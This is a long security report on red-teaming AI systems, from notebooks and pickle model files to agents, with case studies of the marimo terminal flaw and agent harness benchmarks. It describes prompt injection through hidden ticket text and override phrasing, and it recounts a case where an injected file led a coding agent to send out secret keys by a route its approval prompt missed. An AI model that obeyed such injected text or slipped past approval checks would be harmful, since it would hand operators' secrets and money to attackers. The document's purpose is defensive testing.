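# Red-Teaming and Automated Security Testing of AI Notebooks, Endpoints, Agents and Pipelines

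## What is tested, and how it differs from testing a model

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, with permission, to find weaknesses before others do. The term comes from war games such as Kriegsspiel, which the Prussian army adopted in 1812 and which used blue pieces for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, and it spread to AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace this history in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* and argue that AI red-teaming has become too narrow, looking for flaws in individual models while giving little attention to the systems around them.

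The AI stack is everything a company uses to build and run an AI product, including notebooks, data, model files, servers, agents, pipelines and the model itself. Testing all of it takes skills from ordinary computer security and from AI research, but specialists in the two fields mostly work separately. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about red teams in computer security and 99 about red teams in AI. None of the computer-security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Every AI paper did, but none reported scanning a system or exploiting a conventional software flaw.

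### One product, from notebook to release

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to handle its support tickets. A developer starts in a notebook, an interactive document that mixes code, text and results and runs its code on a server. There the developer loads two years of old tickets and further trains a freely downloadable language model on the shop's replies. The server runs any code it receives, so an outsider who can connect without logging in gets access to the tickets, the passwords to the shop's data store and some expensive processors. *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction* notes that people often start Jupyter, a widely used notebook server, with its login switched off.

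Training produces a model file, and the file's format can create a security risk. To store a complicated object, a program converts it into bytes, and rebuilding the object from those bytes is called deserialisation. Many model files contain data in Python's pickle format, which stores a list of steps for rebuilding the object. The loading program carries out these steps in order, whatever they are, and a step can call a named function. Suppose an attacker adds a step to the shop's model file that creates an empty text file on the desktop. When the developer loads the model, the text file appears, and the model answers questions exactly as before. A step that copied passwords would run the same way on every machine that loaded the model. This vulnerability is called unsafe deserialisation. NVIDIA lets researchers use pickle during development but blocks it everywhere else and converts production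 models to a format less prone to running code, such as ONNX.

An inference server then loads the file and answers requests at a network address, its endpoint. An attacker who takes over that server can read customers' questions as they arrive, copy the model, and search the shop's internal network from a machine the rest of the network trusts. If the endpoint has no login or no limit on requests, an attacker with enough queries can train a working copy of the model from its answers without breaking in.

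The agent is the program in which the language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The shop's agent can read tickets, look up orders, send e-mail and issue refunds. It may reach some of these tools through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. An attacker who steers the agent gains its access to other customers' orders and the shop's money.

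Steering the agent can be easy, because a language model receives everything as one stream of tokens, or word fragments. The shop's standing instructions, the customer's question and any web page that the agent looks up all arrive in that stream. According to *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), Perez and Ribeiro first showed that a plain request to ignore the previous prompt could displace the operator's instructions. Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instruction to the agent, and indirect when the instruction is hidden in content that the agent reads. A harmless example of the indirect kind is a ticket about a broken kettle that also asks, in white text on a white background, for the reply to end with a fact about penguins. If the reply does, the injection has worked, and the attacker needed only the ability to file a ticket, which every customer has.

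Database programmers once had a similar problem when a name typed into a web form could contain a database command. They solved it by sending the command and the data separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that language models have no such separation. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data.

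The last thing tested is the CI/CD pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and release the shop's software each time its code changes. The pipeline has the credentials to publish that software, and it installs code written by outsiders. An attacker who gets into it can put a malicious change into the next release, which the shop will then deploy to its own servers.

### The kinds of test

Static analysis searches source code or files for flaws without running them. Dynamic testing sends inputs to a running system and watches what it does. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for the US standards agency NIST, compares the two. A static scanner can identify the file, the line and sometimes the path through the program that leads to a flaw. However, some of its warnings are false alarms, and it has trouble with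 login checks, access rules and misuse of cryptography. Dynamic testing raises few false alarms, because the tester has seen the program fail, but it covers only the inputs that a person or tool tried. The minimum standard leaves out configuration files and the specialised testing of machine-learning code, although much of the AI stack consists of such files and code.

A configuration audit fills part of that gap. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes it as comparing a system's settings with a security checklist. In the shop, an auditor would check whether the inference server requires a login and whether the agent's account can delete orders when it needs only to read them. According to the guide, hands-on testing is less likely than a review of documents and settings to find weaknesses in policy and configuration, because testers have little time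 and avoid breaking things.

In a penetration test, people attack a defined system for a limited time and report the flaws they find, with fixes. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* adds that most such tests look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any one of them. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) places the penetration test between two other exercises. A vulnerability assessment is broader and shallower. The assessors list every component, including datasets and model versions, match the list against known threats and record the weaknesses without exploiting them. They might record an outdated machine-learning library, but they would not show what an intruder could do with it. A red-team engagement goes deeper. The team pursues one objective, such as stealing the model, and may use any technique within agreed legal and ethical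 limits, often without the defenders' knowledge. It does not try to list every flaw, so an organisation that commissions only red-teaming can still have many unknown flaws.

Automated adversarial testing uses software as the attacker. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual setup as an attack model that writes the attacks, a target, and a judge model that decides whether each attack worked. The review prefers newer models as judges and older models as attackers, because older models' weaker safety training makes them more likely to write harmful text. An adaptive attacker, human or automated, changes its attacks in response to the defence.

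| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Source code, notebooks or model files, not running | Warnings, often with file and line | Access rules and login checks |
| Configuration audit | Settings, permissions and a checklist | Settings that fall short | Flaws in the code itself |
| Dynamic testing | A running system and many inputs | Inputs that cause failures | Behaviour that no input triggered |
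| Penetration test | A defined target, rules and a time limit | Proven flaws, their impact and fixes | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Red-teaming | An adversary's objective | A route to the objective, and what the defenders noticed | Flaws off that route |
| Automated adversarial testing | A target, a goal, an attack model and a judge | An attack success rate and the attacks that worked | Whatever the judge misreads |

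OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes software security guidance, arranges these methods into eight steps in *AI security testing*. Testers set the scope, study the system, identify threats, write attack scenarios, run them, assess the risks, decide on remedies, and retest after the fixes. The first version of OWASP's separate *AI Testing Guide*, released in November 2025 (OWASP, 2025), sorts test cases into four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data.

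### The model alone and the whole system

Testing a model alone means sending it prompts and having a person or another model judge the text it returns. Testing a system means attacking the deployed product, with its filters, tools, permissions and network rules in place. OWASP therefore recommends sending attacks to the system's public interface rather than directly to the model, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production.

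The attacker's access differs too. A model tester has a prompt box or, for an open model, the weights. A system tester starts wherever a real attacker could, such as the ticket form, a web page that the agent will read, an open network port, or a software package that the shop installs. Sinha and colleagues explain that attackers go for the weakest part of a product, whether or not it counts as AI.

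A finding in a model test is unacceptable text, and the tester counts how often it appears, whereas a finding in a system test is an event, such as a refund sent to a stranger or a command run on the server. In one OWASP sample test that fits the shop, the tester files a support ticket containing a white-on-white instruction for the assistant to fetch the main database password and put it in the answer. The test automatically checks whether the password tool ran and whether any tool then sent data outside, regardless of how the model worded its reply. OWASP also wants testers to bypass the model and send forged requests straight to the tools' access controls, since a rule that exists only in the model's instructions gives no protection once an injection succeeds.

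The two kinds of flaw also differ in who can fix them. The shop's own engineers can close an open port or add a missing login check, often with a small change. A weakness in the model's behaviour is for the model's developer to fix, and the developer may have no fix. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them, for over a decade with little progress on robustness. Some conventional security flaws can't be patched either, such as the Spectre weaknesses in processors. For those, engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder and add further layers of defence, and Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for models.

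Some people conclude the opposite from these differences. They want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI flaws because they think security's old procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that an attacker's route through a product crosses the boundary between AI flaws and conventional security flaws anyway. Their reply is convincing for a product like the shop's assistant, but less so for harms such as a chatbot's effect on a distressed user, where a psychologist may notice more than a penetration tester.

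The shop's model could refuse every harmful request in a large test set while the product remained insecure. The model file might run code when it loads, or the refund tool might accept any order number from anyone. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four faults outside the model that recurred over six months of testing agents: no access control, tools that allow arbitrary code to run, no limits on outgoing network traffic, and passwords in plain text. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* warns of another fault, which involves both the model and the software. Developers pass the model's output to Python functions that run text as code, so a successful prompt injection becomes remote code execution.

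A system can also stay secure when its model fails a test. Suppose that a hidden instruction in a ticket causes the shop's model to request a refund of 5,000 pounds to a new account. The refund service finds that the order cost 30 pounds and that the money must go back to the original card, so it refuses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* builds its whole position on this case. It treats the model as an untrusted part, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and does not count a forbidden action as a security violation if something blocks it in time. The blocking has to cover every way of doing the forbidden action, though. In one of the paper's eleven real attacks, a malicious prompt in a code file led Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out inside a network lookup. The tool asked for human approval before many commands that could send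 data out, but not before `ping`, a simple connection test. A refund check also doesn't stop an insulting or false reply, which reaches the customer as text without going through the check.

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how much a model's surroundings matter. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) places the same language models in different harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools, memory and permissions. Each of its 128 cases pairs an ordinary task with a hostile instruction in a file, message or web page that the agent encounters during the task. Each case ran three times in a sandbox with simulated services, and a separate model, GPT-5.4, judged the records. The figures below are attack success rates, in percent, for the four models tested in all three harnesses.

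| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot but the second worst in OpenClaw, so a ranking from one harness would mislead a buyer who uses another. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly pointed out the danger in 92.2% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 54.7%. In at least 46.9% of runs, then, the model must have flagged the danger and the attack still succeeded. A tester who read only the model's words would have scored many of those runs as good behaviour.

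A low attack success rate can also mislead, because an agent that cannot find the refund button will never issue a fraudulent refund and could wrongly be counted as secure. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by pairing each attack on a web-browsing agent with a harmless task that needs the same clicks. It counts a defence only if the agent can complete the harmless task. With this control, the harness, the model and the interaction between them each had a statistically significant effect on security. The open-source harnesses in the study let through 32.55% of attacks overall.

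### NVIDIA's grid

An organisation that accepts all this has to keep track of who tests what, and NVIDIA's introduction to its AI red team offers a grid for doing so. One side lists the phases of a model's life: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end-of-life. The other lists four kinds of assessment. Reconnaissance gathers what an attacker could learn about the target. Technical vulnerabilities are the traditional flaws of software and servers. Model vulnerabilities come mostly from research and include evasion (inputs that fool the model), extraction (copying it through its answers), poisoning (corrupting its training data) and attacks that recover training data or reveal whose data went into it. Harm and abuse covers misuse of the model, bias, and a poor fit with the setting where people use it.

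For the shop's assistant in its deployment phase, reconnaissance would find the endpoint's address and perhaps the name of the underlying model. Under technical vulnerabilities, a tester would look for missing logins and old server software. Under model vulnerabilities, they would look for a way to copy the model through its answers. Under harm and abuse, they might find that a customer can get the assistant to write convincing scam e-mails in the shop's name. Offensive security staff can fill the cells for reconnaissance and technical vulnerabilities, machine-learning researchers those for model vulnerabilities, and a responsible-AI team those for harm and abuse. NVIDIA prefers to have these groups work together, and reports that its security people now appear on academic papers while its data scientists receive CVEs, the public identifiers for disclosed software flaws.

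The grid has the technical, reputational and compliance risks that managers answer for above it, and the technology in use, the company network and the internet below it. An organisation can put a security control at each boundary between phases, such as the ban on pickle files outside development. NVIDIA also suggests tabletop exercises. In one, someone is scanning the internal network from the inference server that hosts a language model, and participants must work out which cells of the grid the scan involves and who would notice it.

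The grid classifies work but does not prescribe any. Its phases follow a trained model from planning to retirement, so an agent's tools and permissions have no phase of their own and fall under deployment. Majumdar and colleagues propose system-level red-teaming that covers seven stages and starts earlier than most testers do, at inception, when the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all.

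### Why testing has to continue

The shop's product keeps changing after release. Engineers change the code weekly. Someone rewrites the assistant's instructions or swaps in a newer model, which may, as the harness figures suggest, behave quite differently in the same surroundings. A colleague adds a calendar tool, which gives the agent a new way to send information out. The shop can also become less safe even when nobody changes anything, because attackers publish new techniques and, as Black and colleagues point out, someone may report a new vulnerability in existing code at any time.

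Teams usually respond by putting tests into the release pipeline. Static scans can run every time a developer submits a change. Once an engineer fixes a flaw that a tester found, the attack that exposed it becomes a regression test, which runs after every change to check that the flaw has not returned. *AISVS*, OWASP's checklist of security requirements for AI, has three levels of strictness and is meant for use in release pipelines, audits and penetration tests.

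One clean run of a regression test is usually enough for ordinary software, but not for a model, because the same input can produce different outputs. OWASP therefore asks for rates over repeated runs instead of a single pass or fail. If an injection works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 3%, a suite that tries the attack 20 times will record no successes about 54% of the time and report the flaw as fixed. It would need 99 attempts to bring that error rate below 5%. An attacker who submits the injection in 100 tickets has about a 95% chance that at least one works.

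Rerunning a fixed suite of attacks does not test for newer ones. OWASP advises testers to rerun the suite regularly, at least before each deployment, and to review each time which attacks it should include.

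## Notebooks: NVIDIA's scans and the marimo flaw

Three programs run a notebook, though it looks like one web page. The browser displays the document, which consists of cells of code and text. When the shop's developer runs a cell, the browser sends the code to the notebook server, which may be on the same laptop, on an office machine or in the cloud. The server passes the code to a kernel, a separate process that executes it and keeps the results in memory for later cells. The output returns to the browser and appears under the cell. Some of this traffic uses WebSockets, connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time.

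Because the server runs any code it receives, it relies mostly on the login to keep strangers out. Nizry explains in *More than just data* that a Jupyter server by default creates a random token when it starts and checks requests for it. Anyone who has the token, or finds a way around it, can run code as if they were the developer. Notebook software usually also includes a file browser and a terminal, which gives command-line access to the server. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) counts both as possible targets for an attacker.

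The machine often holds other passwords besides the one for the ticket database, because the developer's code also copies data to cloud storage, downloads a model and records the training runs on an outside service, and each step can need its own password or key. To avoid retyping them, developers usually keep them in environment variables, which are named values that programs on the server can read, or in a small text file called `.env`. An intruder who can run a single cell can print them all. The cloud security company Sysdig adds in *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) that research teams frequently deploy notebook tools outside the standard security review, sometimes with broad cloud credentials.

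### jupysec: auditing the settings

NVIDIA's AI red team often found Jupyter in its assessments and wrote a tool, jupysec, to check its configuration. NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments* describes almost 100 rules. Each rule looks for a setting or file that, in the red team's experience, may be a vulnerability, a route for an attacker or a trace of an attacker.

One risky setting is the network address on which the server listens. By default, a Jupyter server accepts requests only from its own machine. A developer who wants to reach it from home can change one line in a settings file, but this may also open the server to everyone else on the network. Another risky setting controls protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious web page makes the developer's own browser send code to the notebook server. Jupyter has this protection on by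 default, but an intruder who can edit the settings file can turn it off and come back later through the browser.

These settings may be spread over a dozen files and command-line tools, so even a careful user can lose track of them. In the slides for the 2023 talk *Jupysec*, Lucas asks whether a user follows best practice and whether the running server is configured the way the user thinks it is. Reading the settings files is "necessary, but not sufficient" to answer the second question. For instance, a developer can override a file with an option typed at launch, and the file will still look safe.

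A user can run jupysec as a script or as an extension to JupyterLab, the main Jupyter interface. In the extension, the user clicks a report button, and the server checks that the user is logged in, runs all the rules and returns the findings. Each finding includes a category, the file that triggered it, the offending line, an explanation of the risk and a recommended fix.

NVIDIA's example is a script in a startup folder. Any script there runs each time JupyterLab launches with that user profile, and jupysec reports it as possible code execution. The script may well just connect the developer to remote storage, but an intruder could use the same folder to send the developer's data to the intruder's server. The rule matches both scripts. To tell them apart, someone has to know who wrote the script and whether the address it contacts belongs to the company.

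The same ambiguity is a good reason not to automate the repair. If jupysec deleted the script, a developer who relied on it would lose the storage connection, and NVIDIA says that automatic fixes would almost certainly break something. The tool also keeps no record between runs, so a team that wants to know which settings have changed has to save the reports and compare them. With the extension, the server under examination produces the report, so an intruder who already controls that server could presumably edit the findings.

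### The 2023 scan of Kaggle

jupysec examines a notebook's surroundings and doesn't judge the code that researchers write in it. For that, NVIDIA's red team used a large collection of code from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. NVIDIA analysed around 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that ran on the site between April 2020 and August 2023. The results are now a historical record of how people wrote machine-learning code in those years.

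The team searched for credentials with TruffleHog, an open-source tool that looks for text resembling known kinds of password or key. TruffleHog can also check with the issuing service whether a credential still works, and the team kept only the ones that did. This left more than 140 different credentials for services including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub. Anyone who downloaded the public dataset could have used them. NVIDIA reported them to Kaggle on 24 August 2023.

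The team used Semgrep, a static analyser that checks source code against a set of rules, to find flaws in the code itself. Semgrep did not read notebooks directly, so the team first converted them to ordinary Python files. The team then applied 162 rules, some from Semgrep's standard Python set and some from the security firm Trail of Bits, whose rules focus more on machine learning.

The most common risk was unsafe deserialisation. Researchers had imported the pickle module almost 5,000 times, compared with nine direct imports of the safer ONNX format. The team also found over 45,000 places where code loaded pickle files through the popular data libraries pandas, joblib or NumPy. A search for the word "pickle" alone would miss many of those. In one notebook, a loop loaded every file in a set of folders with pickle allowed, so a single malicious file in any of them could have run an attacker's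 code.

Neither number measures how many people an attacker could have harmed. Loading a pickle file is dangerous only if someone can tamper with it, and the team found no case where researchers loaded one from a source that would be easy to hijack. Kaggle also runs each notebook in a temporary environment, isolated from the user's own machine. NVIDIA expected only some of the findings to be exploitable. The credentials are stronger evidence because the keys worked, but the team found 140 in 3.5 million files, or about one per 25,000. That ratio is rough, since many of the files are versions of the same notebook.

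NVIDIA listed other limits. All the code came from one site, where competitions reward speed and accuracy and usually supply the data. TruffleHog could find only credential types it had detectors for, and a rule set with many deserialisation rules will produce many deserialisation findings. NVIDIA suggested that code on GitHub might look more secure, since more of it goes into production. But NVIDIA's similar analysis of over 300 highly ranked machine-learning projects there still found hard-coded credentials and the full range of other problems.

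The team packaged the two scanners as a single tool, lintML, so other organisations could repeat the scan on their own code. The team recommends running such checks before a developer's changes leave the laptop. Deleting a key from a file after it has reached a shared repository doesn't help much, because the old version stays in the history.

### Keys in saved output

Later evidence suggests that the problem continued after the scan. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian counted 23.8 million hard-coded secrets in public GitHub changes made during 2024, 25% more than the year before. The paper warns that this is a vendor's measurement. The total depends on what GitGuardian's detectors recognise and how they treat duplicates, and a detected key may have stopped working long ago, so the figure is less certain than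 NVIDIA's much smaller count of 140 keys.

GitGuardian's figure covers all file types. *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, by Wiz, another cloud security company, looked at which types leak most. Wiz scanned thousands of public repositories over about a month and found hundreds of secrets, counting only those it had confirmed as valid. Notebook files leaked more than any other type. The most common secrets in them were keys for Hugging Face, which hosts models, followed by Azure OpenAI and the experiment tracker Weights & Biases.

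Notebooks can leak secrets because, unlike ordinary source files, they save their output. In one case that Wiz found, a developer correctly loaded a key from the environment instead of pasting it into the code, but then printed the loaded settings to check them. The notebook saved the key in plain text beneath the cell. Some diagnostic functions also print keys without the developer asking for them. Git, the usual system for sharing code, can't ignore a notebook's output without ignoring the whole file.

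NVIDIA's method of converting notebooks to Python scripts and scanning them with Semgrep also misses output, because the conversion normally drops it. A team should therefore search the original file for secrets, as NVIDIA did with TruffleHog, and clear the output before sharing the notebook.

Scanners also struggle to keep up with new services. Wiz lists keys that at least one popular scanner missed, including those for Perplexity, Groq, NVIDIA's model service and Weights & Biases, whose keys were among the most common leaks in notebooks. A clean report may mean only that the scanner didn't recognize a key's format. Wiz sells a scanner that covers most of these formats, so it has an interest in the comparison. It also didn't publish how it chose the repositories, and says the study was not systematic. Its figures are better evidence of where leaks tend to occur than of how common they are.

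Wiz's most useful finding for companies may be that 56% of the secrets that could affect a company were in employees' personal repositories, which a scan of the company's own code would not cover.

### Flaws in the notebook software

In *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025) collected 8,647 notebooks from active GitHub projects and 1,038 from Kaggle competitions to study their bugs. They sorted the bugs by cause after examining 230 of them by hand. Configuration errors were among the most common, but these were mostly wrong file paths and unspecified library versions, not the open servers and disabled protections that jupysec looks for.

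Jiang and colleagues found no security issues in the notebook documents themselves. NVIDIA and Wiz did, probably because they searched for passwords directly. On GitHub, Jiang's team identified bugs largely by looking for changes whose descriptions contained words such as "fix", "bug" or "patch". A password pasted into a cell doesn't stop the notebook from working, so its owner has no bug to fix.

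Jiang and colleagues did find security flaws in the server software. They gathered 40,962 changes from 156 repositories of the main Jupyter projects, then used a keyword search, a language model and their own reading to narrow these to 62 that dealt with security. Nineteen repaired failed protections, mostly against the request forgery described above, and 17 dealt with access control. One add-on, nbgitpuller, needed a fix "making sure that all endpoints are authenticated". Sixty-two is probably an undercount, since the search would miss any repair whose description didn't mention security.

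Some of the changes instead relaxed a protection. For example, developers had silenced warnings about missing encryption for people who run a server only for themselves. This makes sense on a laptop but becomes dangerous when someone copies the set-up to a shared machine. Jupyter began as a tool for one person on one computer, but many organisations now run it on company networks and in the cloud.

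An attacker can also exploit the program that opens the notebook. Nizry, who works for the code-analysis company Sonar, found a flaw that allowed this in JupyterLab Desktop, which runs as an ordinary application. Jupyter treats a notebook from someone else as untrusted and blocks scripts hidden in it. Links in such a notebook are supposed to open in a separate window with no special access, but links inside mathematical formulas opened in the notebook's own window. The linked page could then get the server's address, including the login token, from the application. With the token, an attacker could upload a notebook, mark it as trusted and run code on the victim's machine. The victim only had to open a shared notebook and click on a formula. Jupyter's maintainers fixed the link handling about a week after the report, in August 2025, but they have stopped maintaining the desktop application.

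### The marimo flaw

marimo is an open-source Python notebook designed as a modern alternative to Jupyter, with about 20,000 stars on GitHub. Like Jupyter, it offers a terminal in the browser. On 8 April 2026 its maintainers published an advisory about that terminal, and the flaw later received the number CVE-2026-39987 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

According to the advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-407* (2026) reproduces, the flaw came from how marimo split up login checks. Middleware labelled each incoming connection as logged in or not but did not reject unauthenticated WebSocket connections, so each endpoint had to check the label and refuse them itself. The notebook endpoint did this, but the terminal endpoint checked only whether marimo was in editing mode and whether the machine supported a terminal. If both were true, it accepted the connection and opened a command line.

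Any outsider who could reach the server could therefore run commands over a single connection. In the default set-up for Docker, a common way to package and run software, those commands had full administrator rights within the container. Switching on marimo's login did not prevent this, because the terminal did not require it.

Sysdig set up decoy servers running the vulnerable version within hours of the advisory. The first attack came at 07:31 UTC the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory was published, when a script took nine seconds to confirm that commands would run. The attacker came back two minutes later to look around by hand. At 07:43, in a session of less than three minutes, the attacker read the `.env` file, which held realistic but fake cloud keys, and looked for keys used to log in to other machines. Over an hour later, the attacker read the same file again.

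The 9 hours and 41 minutes are best read as an upper limit, because Sysdig could see only attacks on its own decoys and someone may have attacked a real server earlier. It is also unclear how much work the attacker had to do. Sysdig says that no public exploit code existed and that the attacker built an exploit from the advisory. But the copy of the advisory in OSV's database, published in June, contains a short working example, so either the maintainers added it after the first attack or the attacker had very little to build.

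Sysdig also suggests, based on this speed, that attackers are using AI to read advisories. This attack provides little evidence for that, since Sysdig describes a person typing basic commands, getting one wrong and pausing for six minutes.

That speed was not unusual by 2026. A month earlier, attackers had begun exploiting a flaw in Langflow, an open-source AI platform, within 20 hours of its advisory, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). Langflow has more than seven times as many GitHub stars as marimo, but marimo's smaller user base gave its users no extra time. According to the Zero Day Clock project, which Sysdig cites, the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to a matter of hours in recent years.

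The flaw still had no CVE number when Sysdig published its report on 9 April, so a tool that looks for known CVEs would not have flagged it during the first attack. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added marimo to its list of exploited flaws on 23 April and gave federal agencies until 7 May to act. That deadline was 29 days after the advisory.

It was also unclear which versions were affected. The advisory gave 0.20.4 as the last vulnerable version. marimo's *Security Release CWE 306 Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* gives 0.22.5, and everyone agrees that 0.23.0 contains the fix. A company running 0.22 that relied on the advisory would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

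### The later intrusions

On 10 May, a month after the fix, an attacker used the flaw to get from a notebook to an internal database. Clark (2026), who leads threat research at Sysdig, reconstructs the route in *AI agent at the wheel*. The attacker collected two cloud credentials from the notebook's machine and used them to fetch a login key from Amazon's store for secrets. The key gave access to a bastion host, a machine through which staff reach a company's internal network. From there the attacker copied the whole database in under two minutes. Clark says the full chain took less than an hour, but the times he gives add up to about 69 minutes, most of which passed between stealing the credentials and using them.

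Clark argues that a language model was choosing the commands on the bastion as it went along. Commands arrived every few seconds from six addresses, and one contained a planning note in Chinese that meant "See what else we can do." The attacker also guessed the table names from Langflow's database layout, but included one table that Langflow doesn't have. Clark concedes that a well-made script could show some of these signs, and bases the argument on their appearing together in one session of less than two minutes.

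A second attack by an AI agent followed on 29 May. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* reports that the agent entered through marimo and escaped the container through a Docker socket, the channel that controls the software running the containers. It then obtained credentials for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. A container limits what an intruder on a notebook server can reach only if the Docker socket is not accessible from inside it.

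In September, Sysdig reported that an attacker had moved from a marimo notebook to a bastion host in eight seconds. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) lists a new connection at 18:57:22, a successful lookup of the stolen cloud key at 18:57:26 and a login at the bastion at 18:57:30. *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that before this eight-second run, the attacker had spent about four hours building and debugging the tools and had stored eight scripts on the compromised machine.

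The longer figure is more useful to a defender. The attacker typed more than 850 commands over nine hours, and the first connection came about six hours before the jump. That left plenty of time for anyone monitoring the system to notice. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* warns that even good network monitors struggle with the encrypted WebSocket traffic that notebooks use.

Sysdig believes that this attacker was a person working without AI. The company had planted a file on the machine that instructed any language model reading it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven attacker that Sysdig had profiled on this flaw repeated the marker, but this one opened the file twice and never did. The result isn't conclusive, because an agent that resisted this indirect prompt injection would not have repeated the marker either. The attacker's hand-built scripts and hours of debugging make a human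 more likely, but defenders can't rely on the injection for long to tell people from agents.

### Which tests could have found the flaw

The most direct test doesn't require knowing about the flaw. A tester starts marimo with its login switched on, lists every endpoint and tries to connect to each one without a token. Every endpoint should refuse the connection, but with the flaw present, the terminal would have opened. The test takes minutes, and the team can repeat it for every release.

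The test is easy to get wrong, however. A scanner that only follows links and sends ordinary web requests may never try a WebSocket, so the list of endpoints should come from the source code. If the tester had run marimo outside editing mode, or on a system without terminal support, the terminal's endpoint would have closed the connection for that reason, and the result would have looked like a correct refusal. A careful tester first connects with a valid token to confirm that the endpoint works, then tries without one.

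The other way to find the flaw is to compare the login checks in the code. General static scanners are weak here because every line of the terminal's code would have been safe behind a login check. The flaw was that the check was missing, and this is visible only by comparison with the notebook's endpoint, which had one. An engineer who knows marimo could write a custom rule, in Semgrep for example, that reports any WebSocket endpoint without a login check. Running the rule in the release pipeline would also catch new endpoints that lack one.

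Both tests raise false alarms on endpoints that are open on purpose, and the Langflow flaw shows why testers still need to check what a stranger can make those endpoints do. Langflow had an endpoint that let anyone run workflows that their owners had made public, so it needed no login. But it also accepted a replacement workflow from the caller, including Python code, and ran that code on the server. A missing-login test would have reported the endpoint, and a developer could truthfully have answered that it was open by design. The researcher who found the flaw argued that adding a login would break the feature, and that the endpoint should instead stop accepting replacement workflows.

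The marimo advisory recommends a common authentication check for all WebSocket endpoints and a terminal that stays off until someone enables it. Under marimo's old design, if a developer forgot the check, anyone could connect, and nobody using the product normally would have noticed. If the common check refuses unauthenticated connections by default, a mistake is more likely to lock out legitimate users, who will complain.

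Other tests would have produced true findings on a vulnerable marimo server without finding the flaw.

| Test | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Settings audit | A login switched on, as intended, and perhaps a server open to the internet |
| Secret scan | Cloud keys in the `.env` file |
| Test of a language model | Nothing, because no model takes part in the connection |
| Check against CVE lists | Nothing at the time of the first attack, and a warning later if the list had the right versions |

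jupysec itself covers only Jupyter, but a version for marimo would have had the same limit. The login setting was correct, and the code ignored it. An audit could still have prevented the attack by reporting that the server accepted connections from the internet, which Sysdig advises against for any notebook without a separate login in front of it.

Ready-made checks for the flaw now exist. Pentest-Tools, a security testing service, lists one for its network scanner as *Marimo &lt;= 0.20.4*. These checks help a company find servers it forgot to update, but only if it scans the machines its research teams set up on their own. A penetration test has the same limitation, because its scope won't include notebooks that the security staff don't know about.

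NVIDIA recommends environment variables as one alternative to putting credentials in code. This keeps keys off GitHub, but an intruder on the server can still read them, and the September attacker took cloud credentials from environment variables. NVIDIA also suggests a service that issues short-lived tokens, which helps more because a stolen token soon stops working. Short-lived tokens wouldn't have stopped the eight-second jump, though, because the attacker's scripts used the key within seconds of looking it up.

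An audit of the cloud account could have prevented that jump. In both May and September, the notebook's credentials had permission to read the bastion's login key from Amazon's store. A notebook that trains a model on support tickets doesn't need that permission, and Sysdig recommends removing it. The attacker would still have had a command line on the notebook server and access to its data, but would have needed another way to reach the bastion.

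## Model files: flaws in loading and the limits of scanners

The shop's developer began with a language model that someone else had trained and published. Many such models come from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one. A model saved as a pickle file can run its author's code as soon as a program loads it, though downloading the file does no harm by itself. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found models on the site that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

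Kellas and colleagues also found that in March 2025, about 45% of the site's popular repositories (those with at least 1,000 downloads a month) still contained pickle models. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found only 9.3%, but they looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, which leaves out older models that people still download. Publishers of new models seem mostly to choose other formats.

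### How a scanner reads a model file

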